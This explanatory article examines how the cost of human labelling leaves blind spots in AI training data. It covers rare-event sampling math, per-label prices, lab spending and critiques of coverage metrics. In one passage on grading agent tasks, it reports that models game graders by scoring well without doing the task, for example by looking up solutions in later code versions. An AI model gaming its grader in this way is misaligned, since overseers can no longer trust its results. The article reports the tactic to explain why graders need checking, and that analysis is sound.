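# Blind spots in training data caused by the cost of human supervision

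## What is a blind spot in supervised training data?

A blind spot in supervised training data is a kind of situation in which an AI system makes systematic errors when in use, and which people rarely or never labelled during its training. For example, a driving system might treat an ambulance as a large white van. Its cameras may record the red markings and flashing lights, but nobody who prepared the training data labelled ambulances differently from vans, so nothing in training taught the system to pull over for ambulances.

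Labelling ambulances in driving footage costs money because someone has to find them in many hours of video, outline them and record what a good driver would have done. Supervision here means any human judgement that enters training, such as a label on a picture, a demonstration, a choice between two answers or a rule for grading. A developer can afford only a limited amount of it, but the system still has to act in situations that the supervision doesn't cover.

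### How models learn from examples

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a wanted answer and adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where engineers write the instructions by hand. A driving system learns to pull over for ambulances from its training examples, not from a rule an engineer wrote. If the examples don't teach it to do so, a reviewer can't find the omission by reading the code.

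In classic supervised learning, a person labels each example with the desired answer. Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text. The text already contains the next token, so nobody has to label anything. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

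Post-training can use very little computation and still determine what users see. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. About 40 people supplied the judgements, and labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Türkoğlu notes that these figures exclude the cost of the labelers' time, traditionally the main expense of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the stage "highly labour-intensive", but adds that synthetic data, which algorithms generate in place of people, is reducing the labour.

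People also decided which situations InstructGPT trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, explains that contractors wrote the first prompts because OpenAI did not yet have an instruction-following model whose users could supply them. The contractors invented some prompts freely and were asked to keep the tasks diverse. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, or worked from the uses that customers had listed when applying for access. Later prompts came mostly from users of the early models. The range of the first training set therefore depended on what a small group of contractors thought of and what early applicants said they wanted, and a situation that occurred to neither group was unlikely to be included.

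### Distributions and coverage

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each one occurs. The deployment distribution is the equivalent for the situations the system meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) writes the training distribution as $p_0$ and the deployment distribution as $p^*$, and notes that developers typically have plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. Coverage is how well the supervised examples represent the situations that arise in deployment.

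An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those in the relevant training data. For example, a photograph of an ambulance is OOD as a driving situation if it resembles none of the examples used to teach the system to drive, even if it resembles thousands of images from a general first stage of training.

Even a representative sample can miss rare cases. Suppose that one road scene in 10,000 contains an ambulance and that a developer labels 2,000 scenes at random. The chance that none of them contains an ambulance is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{2000}$, or about 82%. A fleet that then drives through ten million scenes will encounter an ambulance in roughly a thousand of them.

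### Rare cases, shifted distributions, wrong labels and blind spots

Rare cases are more likely to become blind spots, but developers can cover them if they pay for the data. In June 2017 the city of Chandler, Arizona, helped Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, collect one missing kind of data by closing a street and bringing together ambulances, police cars, fire engines and police motorcycles. CNN (2017) reported that Waymo's vans recorded the lights and sirens for about half a day. Waymo (2017) described teaching its software to work out where a siren was coming from, so that a car might pull over for an ambulance behind it but yield at a junction to one ahead.

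A system can also mishandle situations that are not rare. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had blocked ambulances, driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares or traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) said such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" At the end of November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

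These incidents show that the failures are real and fairly common, but not what caused them. Some may be due to blind spots, since half a day of sirens does not cover an officer waving traffic to a halt. However, NHTSA does not attribute the incidents to missing training data in its letter, and a car can recognise a fire engine correctly and still plan a bad route around it.

A shifted distribution is a difference between $p_0$ and $p^*$ as a whole. A fleet trained in a city with white ambulances might move to one where ambulances are yellow, or to one with more of them. Some shifts do no harm, and statisticians have a standard remedy for others. If the right response to each input stays the same and only the frequencies change, developers can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. When ambulances are ten times as common in the new city, each ambulance in the old data counts ten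 times. The remedy fails when the old data contain no ambulances, because there are no examples to weight. More generally, Amodei and colleagues note that the weighted estimate becomes very noisy unless the two distributions are close, and its variance can even be infinite. They also warn that nobody can test whether the right responses have stayed the same without labels from the new setting, so the assumption can be false without anyone noticing.

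A wrong label is an annotator's mistake, and a second annotator can catch it. For example, a tired annotator might label an ambulance "van" even though the labelling scheme has a category for ambulances. A blind spot may involve no mistake, because the scheme might offer only "large vehicle", which is a correct label for an ambulance.

Blind spots and wrong labels can look alike in the data, and confusing them is dangerous. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a person monitoring a self-driving car. The car passes big white cars many times without slowing down, and the monitor approves each time. When it passes an ambulance in the same way, the monitor objects. All of these judgements are correct, but the car's software registers the ambulance and the big white cars as the same thing, so the single objection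 looks like noise among the approvals. If nine judgements in ten are favourable, a majority vote would label the situation safe. A routine procedure for cleaning up wrong labels would then discard the only evidence of the blind spot.

The ambulance example goes back to Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine an agent that learns to drive in a simulator containing no emergency vehicles, and they give a formal definition. Let $\pi_{sim}$ be the behaviour the agent learned in simulation, and let $A = 1$ mean that an action is unacceptable. A simulator state $s_{sim}$ is a blind spot if

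$$\exists\, s_{real} \ \text{such that}\ A(s_{real}, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})) = 1,$$

where $s_{real}$ is one of the real situations that the agent cannot distinguish from $s_{sim}$. A single real situation in which the learned action is unacceptable is enough.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' agent has a deeper problem than the driving system described at the start, because it lacks the features to tell an ambulance from another vehicle. They note that no amount of simulated experience could teach it the difference. More labels can fix the problem if the cameras register the lights and only the labels are missing. The cost of human supervision can explain missing labels, but not a missing sensor.

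### Known and unknown unknowns

Early research on this kind of failure focused on ordinary classifiers. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost considered a firm that identifies web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. They distinguished two kinds of error. A known unknown is an error the model makes with low confidence, so the firm can send the page to a person. An unknown unknown is an error the model makes with high confidence, and nothing in its output distinguishes the error from a correct answer.

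Finding the second sort by random checking is very expensive. Attenberg and colleagues consider a case where one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page. Among 20,000 pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. A reviewer has to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and also turns up around 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged by mistake. Unusual forms of hatred, such as hatred of dwarves, a real case they mention, are rarer still, and they observe that designers often overlook a case because it is rare.

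A blind spot usually produces high-confidence errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which all the dogs in the training set are black and all the cats are white or brown. A model can get a perfect score on this data by using colour alone and ignoring noses and whiskers. That model labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because the picture fits a pattern that had no exceptions in training. The same applies to the ambulance. If every large white vehicle in the training data was paired with "carry on driving", an ambulance fits that pattern about as well as a van does.

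This tends to be true, but there are exceptions. An unfamiliar vehicle may fall between two categories the system has learned. The system's confidence then drops, so the error is at least visible.

Attenberg and colleagues also found that the confident errors in their study clustered, seemingly in coherent areas that the model missed completely. Lakkaraju and colleagues built on that observation, arguing that systematic gaps in the training data produce errors in specific regions rather than at random. Clustering makes the damage worse because the model fails on a whole class of situations. It also means that a person who finds one white dog has a good idea where to look for the next.

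### From classifiers to language models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the subject a place in AI safety research in 2016, but split it between two of the five practical problems it listed. Amodei and colleagues used an office-cleaning robot as their running example. One problem is oversight. The designers can tell good behaviour from bad, but judging it often is too expensive, which leads to "bad extrapolations from limited samples". The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, yet it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost something. The other problem is distributional shift, where the robot works in a different kind of place from the one it learned to clean. It might meet an office pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues stressed that a system can be confident in its mistakes under these conditions.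 Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings mishear noisy ones with high confidence.

The separation makes sense because each problem can occur without the other, but a blind spot caused by the cost of supervision involves both. Some situations go unlabeled because labeling them is too expensive, and the system then encounters them in deployment. Later work largely kept the two problems separate. In *AI Alignment*, a survey of methods for making AI systems act as people intend, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift as different areas of research. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) criticized existing work for still connecting distribution shift with safety only by informal analogy.

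*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning, human feedback and most other alignment techniques work by changing the distribution of data on which the model trains. If so, the limits of that data also limit the safety training.

The amount of such data has grown enormously since InstructGPT. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) report that post-training now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining. To test what this data does by itself, they skipped pretraining and trained new networks only on worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and one with 14 billion scored 51% on a programming benchmark. Across the tests, these models trailed their pretrained counterparts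 by 8 to 20%. Hassid and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly fits a model to the distributions it covers, and argue that models often fail on those it underrepresents. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the tests posed the same kinds of problems that the models had trained on. The makers of the training sets had filtered out only questions that closely matched the benchmarks.

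Training at larger scale has not spread human judgement evenly across tasks either. In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often check whether an answer is right, so a person can write the check once and use it to grade any number of attempts. Where no such rule is reliable, someone still has to read the answers. Türkoğlu notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained partly with rule-based checks, named tasks without reliable evaluation as an open challenge.

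Supervision is costly, so developers supervise some situations and leave others out, which creates blind spots. In the situations they leave out, no human judgement constrains the system, and its behaviour depends on chance or on the pretraining prior, meaning whatever the model would have done on pretraining alone. Chance plays a role because the training data seldom determine a single solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe how two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently outside it. For example, one driving model might rely on a vehicle's shape and another on the lights on its roof, and their scores on data without ambulances would not reveal which model relied on which feature.

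Each step in this explanation could be wrong in a particular case. Developers sometimes leave a situation out because nobody thought of it, and a larger budget might not have helped, although judging by the 20,000 pages in the hate-speech example, finding overlooked situations seems to be expensive too. A gap in the labels also does no harm if the model generalises correctly to the missing cases. For example, a driving system that learned to give way to fire engines may well give way to ambulances even if nobody labelled any.

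## How much of the deployment distribution can a labelling budget cover?

A labelling budget can cover many common situations that an ordinary person can judge in a minute, but far fewer that are rare, take longer to judge or need an expert. One unit of supervision can cost 20 cents or $20,000. A developer who samples situations at random also has to pay for many ordinary ones before finding a rare one.

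### What one judgement costs

The cheapest labels cost cents. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese data trade, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item, or roughly 22 to 44 US cents. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the other 95%, so 100,000 labels delivered this way would include about 5,000 real ones. This is one order, perhaps an unusually bad one, but it's a reason to treat the size of a cheap dataset as an upper bound on its coverage.

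Asking an ordinary annotator which of two chatbot answers is better costs about $1.30, much more than asking a language model the same question.

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to help train models, condensed-matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Typical offers are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks recruiting platforms' job boards, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents in the four weeks to 4 December 2026, and the same for safety testing. In law, medicine and finance, platform medians ranged from $24 to $300. Some of that gap must come from different work under the same heading, and workers do not necessarily receive the advertised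 rate. Still, the highest offers are far above the public estimates from 2023 cited by Kandpal and Raffel (2025) in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, which were about $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation of every kind.

An hourly rate is also a poor guide to the price of an example, because one example can take hours. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. At $90 an hour, a three-hour task costs $270 before the review, about as much as 200 ordinary comparisons.

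Supervision costs even more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A developer needs an environment (a simulated workplace such as a copy of a shopping site), tasks to do in it, and a grader that scores the attempts. For Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers about prices. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare for complex software engineering. The environment costs extra. SemiAnalysis put the price of a website replica at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack.

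Chinese prices are in a similar range. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) quotes industry sources who put a record of a real user's behaviour at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) and a full recording of a work task at around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500).

| Kind of supervision | Price | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Item at the bottom of a subcontracting chain | $0.22–0.44 | 2.3–4.5 million items, possibly mostly padding |
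| Comparison of two chatbot answers | $1.30 | 770,000 comparisons |
| Specialist at the median advertised rate | $90 an hour | 11,000 hours |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 an hour | 2,500 hours |
| Agent task with a grader | $200–2,000 | 500–5,000 tasks |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000 | 50 tasks |
| Replica of a complex workplace product | $300,000 | 3 replicas |

### What labs spend in total

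TIME reported in 2025 that each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people, a figure repeated in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025). The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year (cited in Barber and Denain). Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' combined spending with American labelling firms at about $500 million a year (cited in EconoTimes, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, 2026).

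More detail is available on Mercor, the company that hired Katya, because its accounts leaked. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models. SiliconANGLE (2025) explained of earlier figures that Mercor's revenue counts everything customers pay, including the large share passed on to the experts. That share is about two-thirds, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. So roughly $410 million went to the people who made the judgements, and the rest covered recruitment, management, other costs and profit.

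Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as marginal training compute in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenues of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the total reported cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

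The two sides of the 3.1 ratio don't match well. A vendor's revenue includes sales to customers other than the developers of those models, and data that a lab bought for models it never released. The compute side leaves out the experiments and failed runs that came before the final one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $6 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $1.8 billion went on running models for users. Bloomberg reported revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI that year, and Forbes about $1.2 billion for Surge AI. Two of the largest labelling firms took in about $2.1 billion from all their customers, about half of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and training. The ratio may be right for final runs, but it reverses if one counts all the compute that goes into developing a model.

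Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per data point. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, trained its M1 model on about 140,000 reinforcement learning samples with $500,000 of compute. At $100 each, the samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. The second case, a database-query model called SkyRL-SQL, used 600 examples and $360 of compute, so its data would have cost 167 times as much as its compute. As Zhu and Kang point out, human data would remain the larger cost in both cases even if their assumed price were ten times too high. However, the $14 million is what human-labelled samples would have cost, not what MiniMax paid, because a developer can also copy answers from another model.

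They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and say that Mercor accounts for much of the increase. I would not read this as growth of the whole market, because if the 2024 total was at least $2.1 billion, an 88-fold rise would put the entire industry's 2023 revenue at around $24 million.

More recent figures are consistent with Epoch AI's. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026. Barber and Denain use a lower projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute, and conclude that compute spending will still far exceed spending on environments. Mercor's annualized revenue from all its customers was about $2 billion in June.

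The leading labs could afford several times as much human judgement as they buy. When one of them leaves a situation unsupervised, it is usually because the money seemed better spent on something else. Smaller developers have less choice about what they leave unsupervised.

Unlike labelled data, most pretraining text costs developers almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel estimated that paying people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, even if the writers typed 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earned $3.85 an hour. Pretraining therefore covers far more situations than any labelling budget could, but the text contains no judgement about how an AI system should act in them.

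### Finding a case, judging it and trusting the judgement

The price of a label combines three costs. Someone has to find an example of the situation, someone has to judge it, and for long or technical cases someone has to make sure that the judgement is right. If a situation makes up a share $p$ of the material, a rough formula for one reliable label is

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{s}{p} + k\,j,$$

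where $s$ is the cost of looking at one sampled item, $j$ is the cost of one proper judgement and $k$ is the number of judgements needed before the developer can trust the result.

For rare events, finding an example costs far more than labelling it. In the hate-speech example from Attenberg and colleagues, a reviewer had to read 20,000 pages to find one that the classifier had missed. At 22 cents a page, that is $4,400, of which 22 cents pays for judging the missed page.

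Minority languages are hard to cover because there are few conversations to sample and few people who can judge them. English is the most listed language on the platforms that AITraining.jobs tracks. The labels need not be expensive. Five judgements on each of 200 kinds of request come to 1,000 labels in one language and 50,000 in fifty languages, which cost $65,000 at $1.30 each. But the developer has to recruit annotators, test them and find a reviewer separately for every language, and for small languages these fixed costs can easily exceed the cost of the labels. If the requests need specialists and each example costs $270, the same 50,000 labels cost $13.5 million. For some combinations of subject and language, such as tax law in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, there may be nobody to hire.

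In expert fields the cases are often easy to find, because users regularly ask chatbots about contracts and symptoms. The cost of judging the answers limits coverage, because an ordinary annotator can't tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. If one attorney spends two hours on an answer and another spends an hour checking it, at $400 an hour each, that answer costs $1,200. The same money would buy over 900 comparisons of everyday answers, so a team that measures its output by the number of labels will tend to drift towards those.

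Long agent tasks are expensive mainly because of the third cost. 凤凰网 reports that companies pay professionals to write grading criteria for work that no simple rule can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. The criteria then need revising, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees described a model that looks up the solution in later versions of the code it is supposed to fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against such tricks.

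A developer also has to know that the task is possible. If the model fails every attempt, the task may be too hard for now or it may be broken. The developer can check by having a second person try to solve it without seeing the answer. Several interviewees would use a task only if the model succeeded at least 2 to 3% of the time, because the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes.

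Money doesn't fully solve this. Founders and researchers told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not especially hard, and that managing them and checking their work was the real bottleneck. One worry was that contractors quietly use language models to do the job. A lab that doubles its budget may therefore get less than twice as many reliable judgements. (There are also cases that people can't judge reliably at any price, which is a separate problem.)

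The price per task may keep rising too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that labs should not spend much less than about $500 on a task, and that this figure will rise about fivefold within a year, because a poor task wastes the expensive compute used to train on it. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this market, but the argument seems right to me as far as it goes. With a fixed budget, though, a fivefold rise in price means a fifth as many tasks, so spending more on the quality of each task narrows the range of situations they cover.

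Budgets have not stayed fixed. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, excluding the cost of the environments. But these tasks resemble each other, which limits how much they cover. Barber and Denain report that one simulated application may support hundreds of tasks, and a researcher told them that tasks should be similar so that they draw on common skills. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so labs also have a reason to buy the same tasks and may end up with the same gaps.

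Labs consider how valuable a situation is as well as how much it costs to label. A founder told Barber and Denain that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and predicted rapid growth in office workflows such as filing expense reports. Labs therefore have two reasons to leave out situations that are hard to grade and bring in no revenue. For example, no customer is paying for a benchmark of what an agent does when it finds a colleague's medical letter while filing expenses.

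### How many random labels a rare event takes

The cost of finding rare events is the easiest of the three to calculate. If an event makes up a share $p$ of deployment and a developer labels $n$ situations at random, the chance that at least one of them contains the event is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms. This gives $n = \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$. The numerator is very close to $-3$, and for small $p$ the denominator is very close to $-p$, so

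$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If an event occurs once in 100,000 situations, a developer needs about 300,000 labels to be fairly confident of seeing it at least once. At $1.30 each, those labels cost $390,000.

One example is rarely enough. A model may learn little from it, and a routine for cleaning up wrong labels may throw it away, as with the monitor's single objection to the passing of the ambulance. Suppose the developer wants at least five. The number of times the event appears very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, and its average has to be about 9.15 before the chance of seeing four or fewer falls to 5%. That takes about 915,000 labels and $1.19 million. Five examples cost only about three times as much as one, because a developer who wants a 95% chance of getting even one has to label enough data to expect about three.

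| Frequency of the event | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Cost at $1.30 per label | Cost at $200 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,900 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $390,000 | $60 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $39 million | $6 billion |

The $200 column represents the cheapest agent tasks, or about two hours of a specialist's time. A large lab can afford to cover events as rare as about one in a million if ordinary annotators can judge them. If the events need a specialist, random labelling becomes unaffordable somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Even a one-in-10-million event happens about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

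Multiplying the table's costs by the number of events would overstate the total, because one random sample serves every event. Spending $390,000 on 300,000 labels gives each event that occurs about once in 100,000 cases a 95% chance of appearing, however many such events there are. A developer can also save money by having a program screen the material and send only the promising cases to people, provided that somebody knows what the program should look for.

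In other ways the calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that the developer can draw a random sample from deployment, which nobody can do before launch. Contractors invented InstructGPT's first prompts, and 300,000 prompts invented by 40 people are not 300,000 independent draws. Agent tasks have the same problem because people design them, and an event the designers never think of will not appear however many tasks they write. The calculation also assumes that the annotator recognises the event. If the labelling scheme offers only "large vehicle", a developer who pays for 300,000 labels may have photographs of three ambulances but no label that distinguishes them from other large vehicles.

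Rare situations can together make up a large share of deployment, even if each one is very uncommon. Suppose that a system meets a million kinds of situation and that the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the first. Words in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. Labelling 100,000 random examples, for $130,000, would cover only about 4% of the kinds, but those kinds would make up 69% of deployment. A million labels would cover 22% of the kinds and 85% of deployment. Ten million labels, for $13 million, would cover 76% of the kinds and 97% of deployment. At 100 million conversations a day, the missing 3% would be almost 3 million conversations daily.

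This example is invented, and a real distribution could have a thinner or fatter tail. But it shows that how much a budget covers can depend heavily on whether one counts conversations or kinds of conversation.

### Estimating what the labels missed

In practice the developer doesn't know the frequencies and has no examples of what the sample missed, but can still estimate how much it missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

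Suppose a company labels 20 customer messages by topic. Eight are about billing, five about refunds, four about passwords, and one each about a death in the family, a visa and a case of fraud. To estimate the share of future messages on topics missing from the sample, the Good-Turing method divides the number of topics seen exactly once by the number of labelled messages. Here that is 3/20, or 15%.

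This works because the next customer message is almost equivalent to one removed at random from the pile of 20. The chance that the removed message's topic appears nowhere else in the pile is 3/20, because three of the messages are the only ones on their topics. The next message comes from the same source, but we compare its topic with those of 20 messages instead of 19.

The algebra makes this exact. Let $P(x)$ be the true frequency of kind $x$ and $f_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once among $n$ labels. Kind $x$ appears exactly once with probability $n\,P(x)\,(1-P(x))^{n-1}$. Summing over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

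$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_x P(x)\,(1-P(x))^{n-1}.$$

The term $(1-P(x))^{n-1}$ is the chance that $n-1$ labels all miss kind $x$, so the right-hand side is the expected share of deployment that a sample of $n-1$ labels leaves unseen. With $n$ labels the expected unseen share is slightly smaller, so $f_1/n$ is an overestimate, but the difference doesn't matter for any realistic $n$.

Using the observed frequencies as probabilities would give badly wrong estimates here. Billing is 8/20 of the sample, refunds 5/20, and so on. These fractions add up to one, so they leave no probability for topics the company hasn't seen yet.

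The estimate also gives the expected cost of finding a new topic. If 15% of messages are on new topics, the company needs about seven more labels to find one, at a cost of around $9. If 1,000 topics appear only once in a million labels, the estimated unseen share is 0.1%, and finding the next new topic takes about 1,000 labels, or $1,300. A developer can track this cost as it rises to decide when random labelling is no longer worth the money.

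However, the estimate doesn't identify the missing situations or measure how much harm they could do. It also assumes that the labels are a random sample from deployment and that somebody has sorted them into kinds, and it depends heavily on how that sorting is done.

### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from kinds that a sample missed completely to kinds that it barely contains. They choose a threshold $\tau$, the smallest number of examples that seems enough for reliable behaviour, and add up the frequencies of all the states (their word for kinds of situation) that fall short of it:

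$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Here $N_n(x)$ is the number of times state $x$ appears among the $n$ examples, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, the formula gives the unseen share that Good-Turing estimates. With $\tau = 5$, it gives the share of deployment for which the developer has four or fewer examples.

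The paper's main test case is wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. It uses 1,533 five-second recordings of two people from a public dataset. Describing each recording only by activity, such as walking or climbing stairs, gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six steps, raised the number of states that appear in the data to 44, and then adding three levels of movement intensity raised it to 78. With the same number of recordings, the average fell from about 110 per state to about 20, and the blind-spot mass rose.

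Pal and colleagues report, as their main result, that about 95% of the deployment distribution lies in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was 0.949 both in a second sensor dataset of 1,674 recordings and in 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis. They take this match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning systems in use.

I don't think the evidence supports that. The 95% figure for the sensors comes from a finer description than the one with 78 states. If 95% of 1,674 recordings are in states with at most four recordings each, there are at least about 400 of those states. The hospital sample is so small that a low figure was hardly possible. Even if the 275 admissions had been spread perfectly, they could have supplied five examples for only 55 diagnoses. Only 14 admissions had diagnoses that reached that threshold, so at most two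 diagnoses did. A hospital with 275,000 admissions on file would get a very different answer with the same kinds of patients and the same diagnostic codes.

More fundamentally, the figure depends on how finely one describes a situation. If the only state is "driving", a few examples bring blind-spot mass to zero. If the description includes the exact speed, the angle of the sun and the colour of every car in view, no two moments match and blind-spot mass is 100%. Neither number measures anything about the car. The choice of threshold has a similar effect. The second sensor dataset contains 122 recordings of forward falls, which is ample if $\tau = 5$ but too few if $\tau = 150$, a value Pal and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper.

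A sensible description would separate two situations only if the right response differs or the model is likely to confuse them. For example, it would give an ambulance and a van different states, but probably not a white van and a grey van. But a developer who could make all these distinctions correctly would already know where most of the blind spots were.

The estimate can also be too low. Although the framework is named after Good-Turing estimation, the reported results use observed frequencies, which give unseen states a weight of zero. With $\tau = 1$ this method always returns zero, however little data there is. The reported calculation counts states with fewer than $\tau$ examples. A full Good-Turing calculation would also count states with exactly $\tau$ examples, so it would give a somewhat higher figure. The recordings in the public dataset also overlap by half and come from only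 two people, so they are far from independent and provide little information about how a third person walks.

Pal and colleagues also derive what they call a coverage-imposed accuracy ceiling:

$$\text{Acc} = (1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}.$$

Here $B$ is the blind-spot mass, and the other two terms on the right are the model's accuracy on states with enough examples and on states without. The equation is an identity that holds for any division of states into two groups, so it limits accuracy only if we also assume something about how badly the model does on states without enough examples.

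The framework's weighted version is more useful. It multiplies each state's frequency by the harm an error there would do. In the paper's example, falls get a weight of 1 and ordinary walking gets 0.2. A developer who can afford another 1,000 labels could use such weights to decide which states to label, and the ranking of states may be informative even when the total is not.

Neither version measures whether the model gets the neglected situations wrong. A sensor model that has learned to recognise walking at one tilt of the chest may well recognise it at a slightly different tilt. Suppose blind-spot mass is 95% and a model is always right where it has enough examples. Its overall accuracy is 90.5% if it is right 90% of the time where it has too few, but 24% if it is right 20% of the time there.

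## Why do models fail where supervision is missing?

A model can still succeed in a situation that nobody labelled. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although both were very rare in its post-training data. A gap in the labels becomes a blind spot when the model extends what it has learned in a way the developers didn't want.

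Models can fail where supervision is missing for at least four reasons. The labels may fit several rules that give different answers on unlabeled cases. A model may have abilities in areas its safety training didn't cover. It may learn the wording of a safe answer without learning when to give it. And training against an automatic grader can lead the model to produce the kinds of answers that the grader judges unreliably.

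### Several rules can fit the same labels

A set of labels rarely determines a single rule, a problem researchers call underdetermination. The problem is worse because a model can learn a simpler rule even when another fits the labels slightly better. A driving system may therefore treat ambulances as vans even if its training data includes a few labelled ambulances.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain why with a result from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. In Bayesian inference, the score of a solution $u$ after $n$ examples is approximately

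$$\log Z_n(u) \approx -n\,\ell(u) - \lambda(u)\log n,$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the solution's average loss (the size of its errors) and $\lambda(u)$ measures its complexity. A simple solution $u$ therefore beats a more accurate but more complex solution $v$ as long as

$$n\,[\ell(u)-\ell(v)] < [\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)]\log n.$$

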